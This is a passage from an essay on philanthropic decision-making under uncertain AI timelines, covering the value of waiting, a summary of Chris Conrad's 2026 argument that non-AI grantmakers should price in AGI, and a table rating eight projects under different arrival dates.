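Pausing whole fields until the effects of AI are clearer would lose the people who would know what to do afterwards. Some of what we learn now will also stay true. Whether chickens suffer in cages, for example, probably doesn't depend on who runs the poultry industry in 2040. Some people favor a pause because they think AI will change the world so much that nobody can make a good plan today, so funders should build up their resources and wait. That reasoning would also stop most work on AI, since AI systems and the laws around them will change at least as much as farming.

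Even if we have no idea whether AI will help or harm a plan, waiting can be worthwhile because the funder may learn more before she has to choose. In the textbook factory example, the firm gained by waiting although the price was as likely to rise as to fall. The possibilities cancel out, leaving the plan as our best guess, only if the funder can't act on the news, either because the project is now or never or because she will have learned nothing by the time she must choose.

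### Grantmakers outside AI

The opposite mistake is to carry on as if AI weren't coming. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026), Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, argues that many funders of global health and animal welfare are making it. He gives at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI will arrive within one to six years. He thinks his colleagues have prepared mainly for the welcome part, a large increase in donations from people who own shares in AI companies. Some are giving away more this year so that the increase will be less abrupt.

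He compares this with the 2024 American election. He says health and climate funders knew that Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, but mostly didn't plan for what he might cut. The comparison supports being ready but is less helpful about dates. Any funder could have written a trigger for the election because it had a fixed day and two likely winners, whereas transformative AI has neither.

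Conrad wants grantmakers to ask what would hold back their field if science became much faster. For meat grown without animals, it might be regulation instead of research, which makes political work more valuable today. He also expects that most fields have neglected projects that would be worth 10 to 100 times an ordinary grant if transformative AI came soon. A project worth ten times as much in that case, and nothing otherwise, is worth more on average than an ordinary grant if the chance of transformative AI coming soon is above 10%. Someone who doubts Conrad's 50% could still accept a chance above 10%. However, he doesn't list such projects, and a funder looking for tenfold returns will probably overestimate a few.

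One reader found it strange that someone could change their mind so much about timelines and not consider moving to AI work. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider it, but thought most would stay where their experience is, and wondered whether his own advice was still a form of denial. He was about 70% confident in the main claim. Another reader liked the advice because it doesn't require anyone to predict correctly when AI will arrive. This is its best feature, since a grant that does well whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2060 doesn't depend on a forecast.

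### Eight projects on three timelines

When a budget is fixed, a project that can't wait has to do more than break even. In the worked example, keeping 100 for three years and then deciding was worth 35.4. If the planner can afford only one project, a project costing 100 that can't wait therefore needs a net gain above 35.4. The feeding programme broke even if 6.4% of the children's future earnings survived AI, but about 12% would have to survive for it to be a better choice than keeping the money.

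Small holding steps usually come first because they cost little and keep a larger choice open. Projects that can't wait come next if they meet the higher standard. The rest of the money stays in reserve, and each postponed project gets a signpost that triggers a review.

The table applies this to eight projects from the earlier examples. A medium cost of delay means the loss might not happen, or builds up gradually. The verdicts in the fourth column assume Ord's median of about 2038. The last two columns show what changes if transformative AI will probably arrive by about 2030, or not until after 2050. Shorter timelines can change a verdict from "fund now" to "drop", but not to "wait".

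| Project | Cost of delay | Exposure to AI | Verdict | If AI comes by about 2030 | If AI comes after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding this year's one-year-olds | High | High for wages, low for survival | Fund now | Fund now if survival and health justify the cost, otherwise drop | Fund now |
| Recording a language's last speakers | High | Low | Fund now | Fund now | Fund now |
| Crop seeds held in only one collection | Medium | Low | Holding step: freeze a second copy | Same | Same |
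| Restoring the Siberian crane | Medium | Medium | Holding step: guard the birds and their wetlands, and freeze cells | Same | Start the full recovery |
| Reservoir for a town losing its river licence | High | Low | Holding step: design and permits now, construction decision in three years | Same, unless the council is over 77% sure that AI will make it unnecessary | Design now and build as soon as permits allow |
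| Replacing a sound water plant | Low | Low, unless construction gets much cheaper | Wait. Signposts: construction prices and the old plant's repair bill | Wait | Replace now if prices aren't falling |
| College for clerical workers or nurses | Low | High | Wait until June 2030 at the latest. Signposts: local clerical jobs and the length of tasks AI completes at work | Wait, and run a nursing course in rented rooms | Build now, in stages |
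| Clean steel furnaces at $1,000 per yearly tonne | Medium | Medium | Wait, apart from a few early plants. Signpost: a price below $646 | Wait for about $365 if AI makes prices fall 20% a year | Buy at $646, or at once if the price stops falling |
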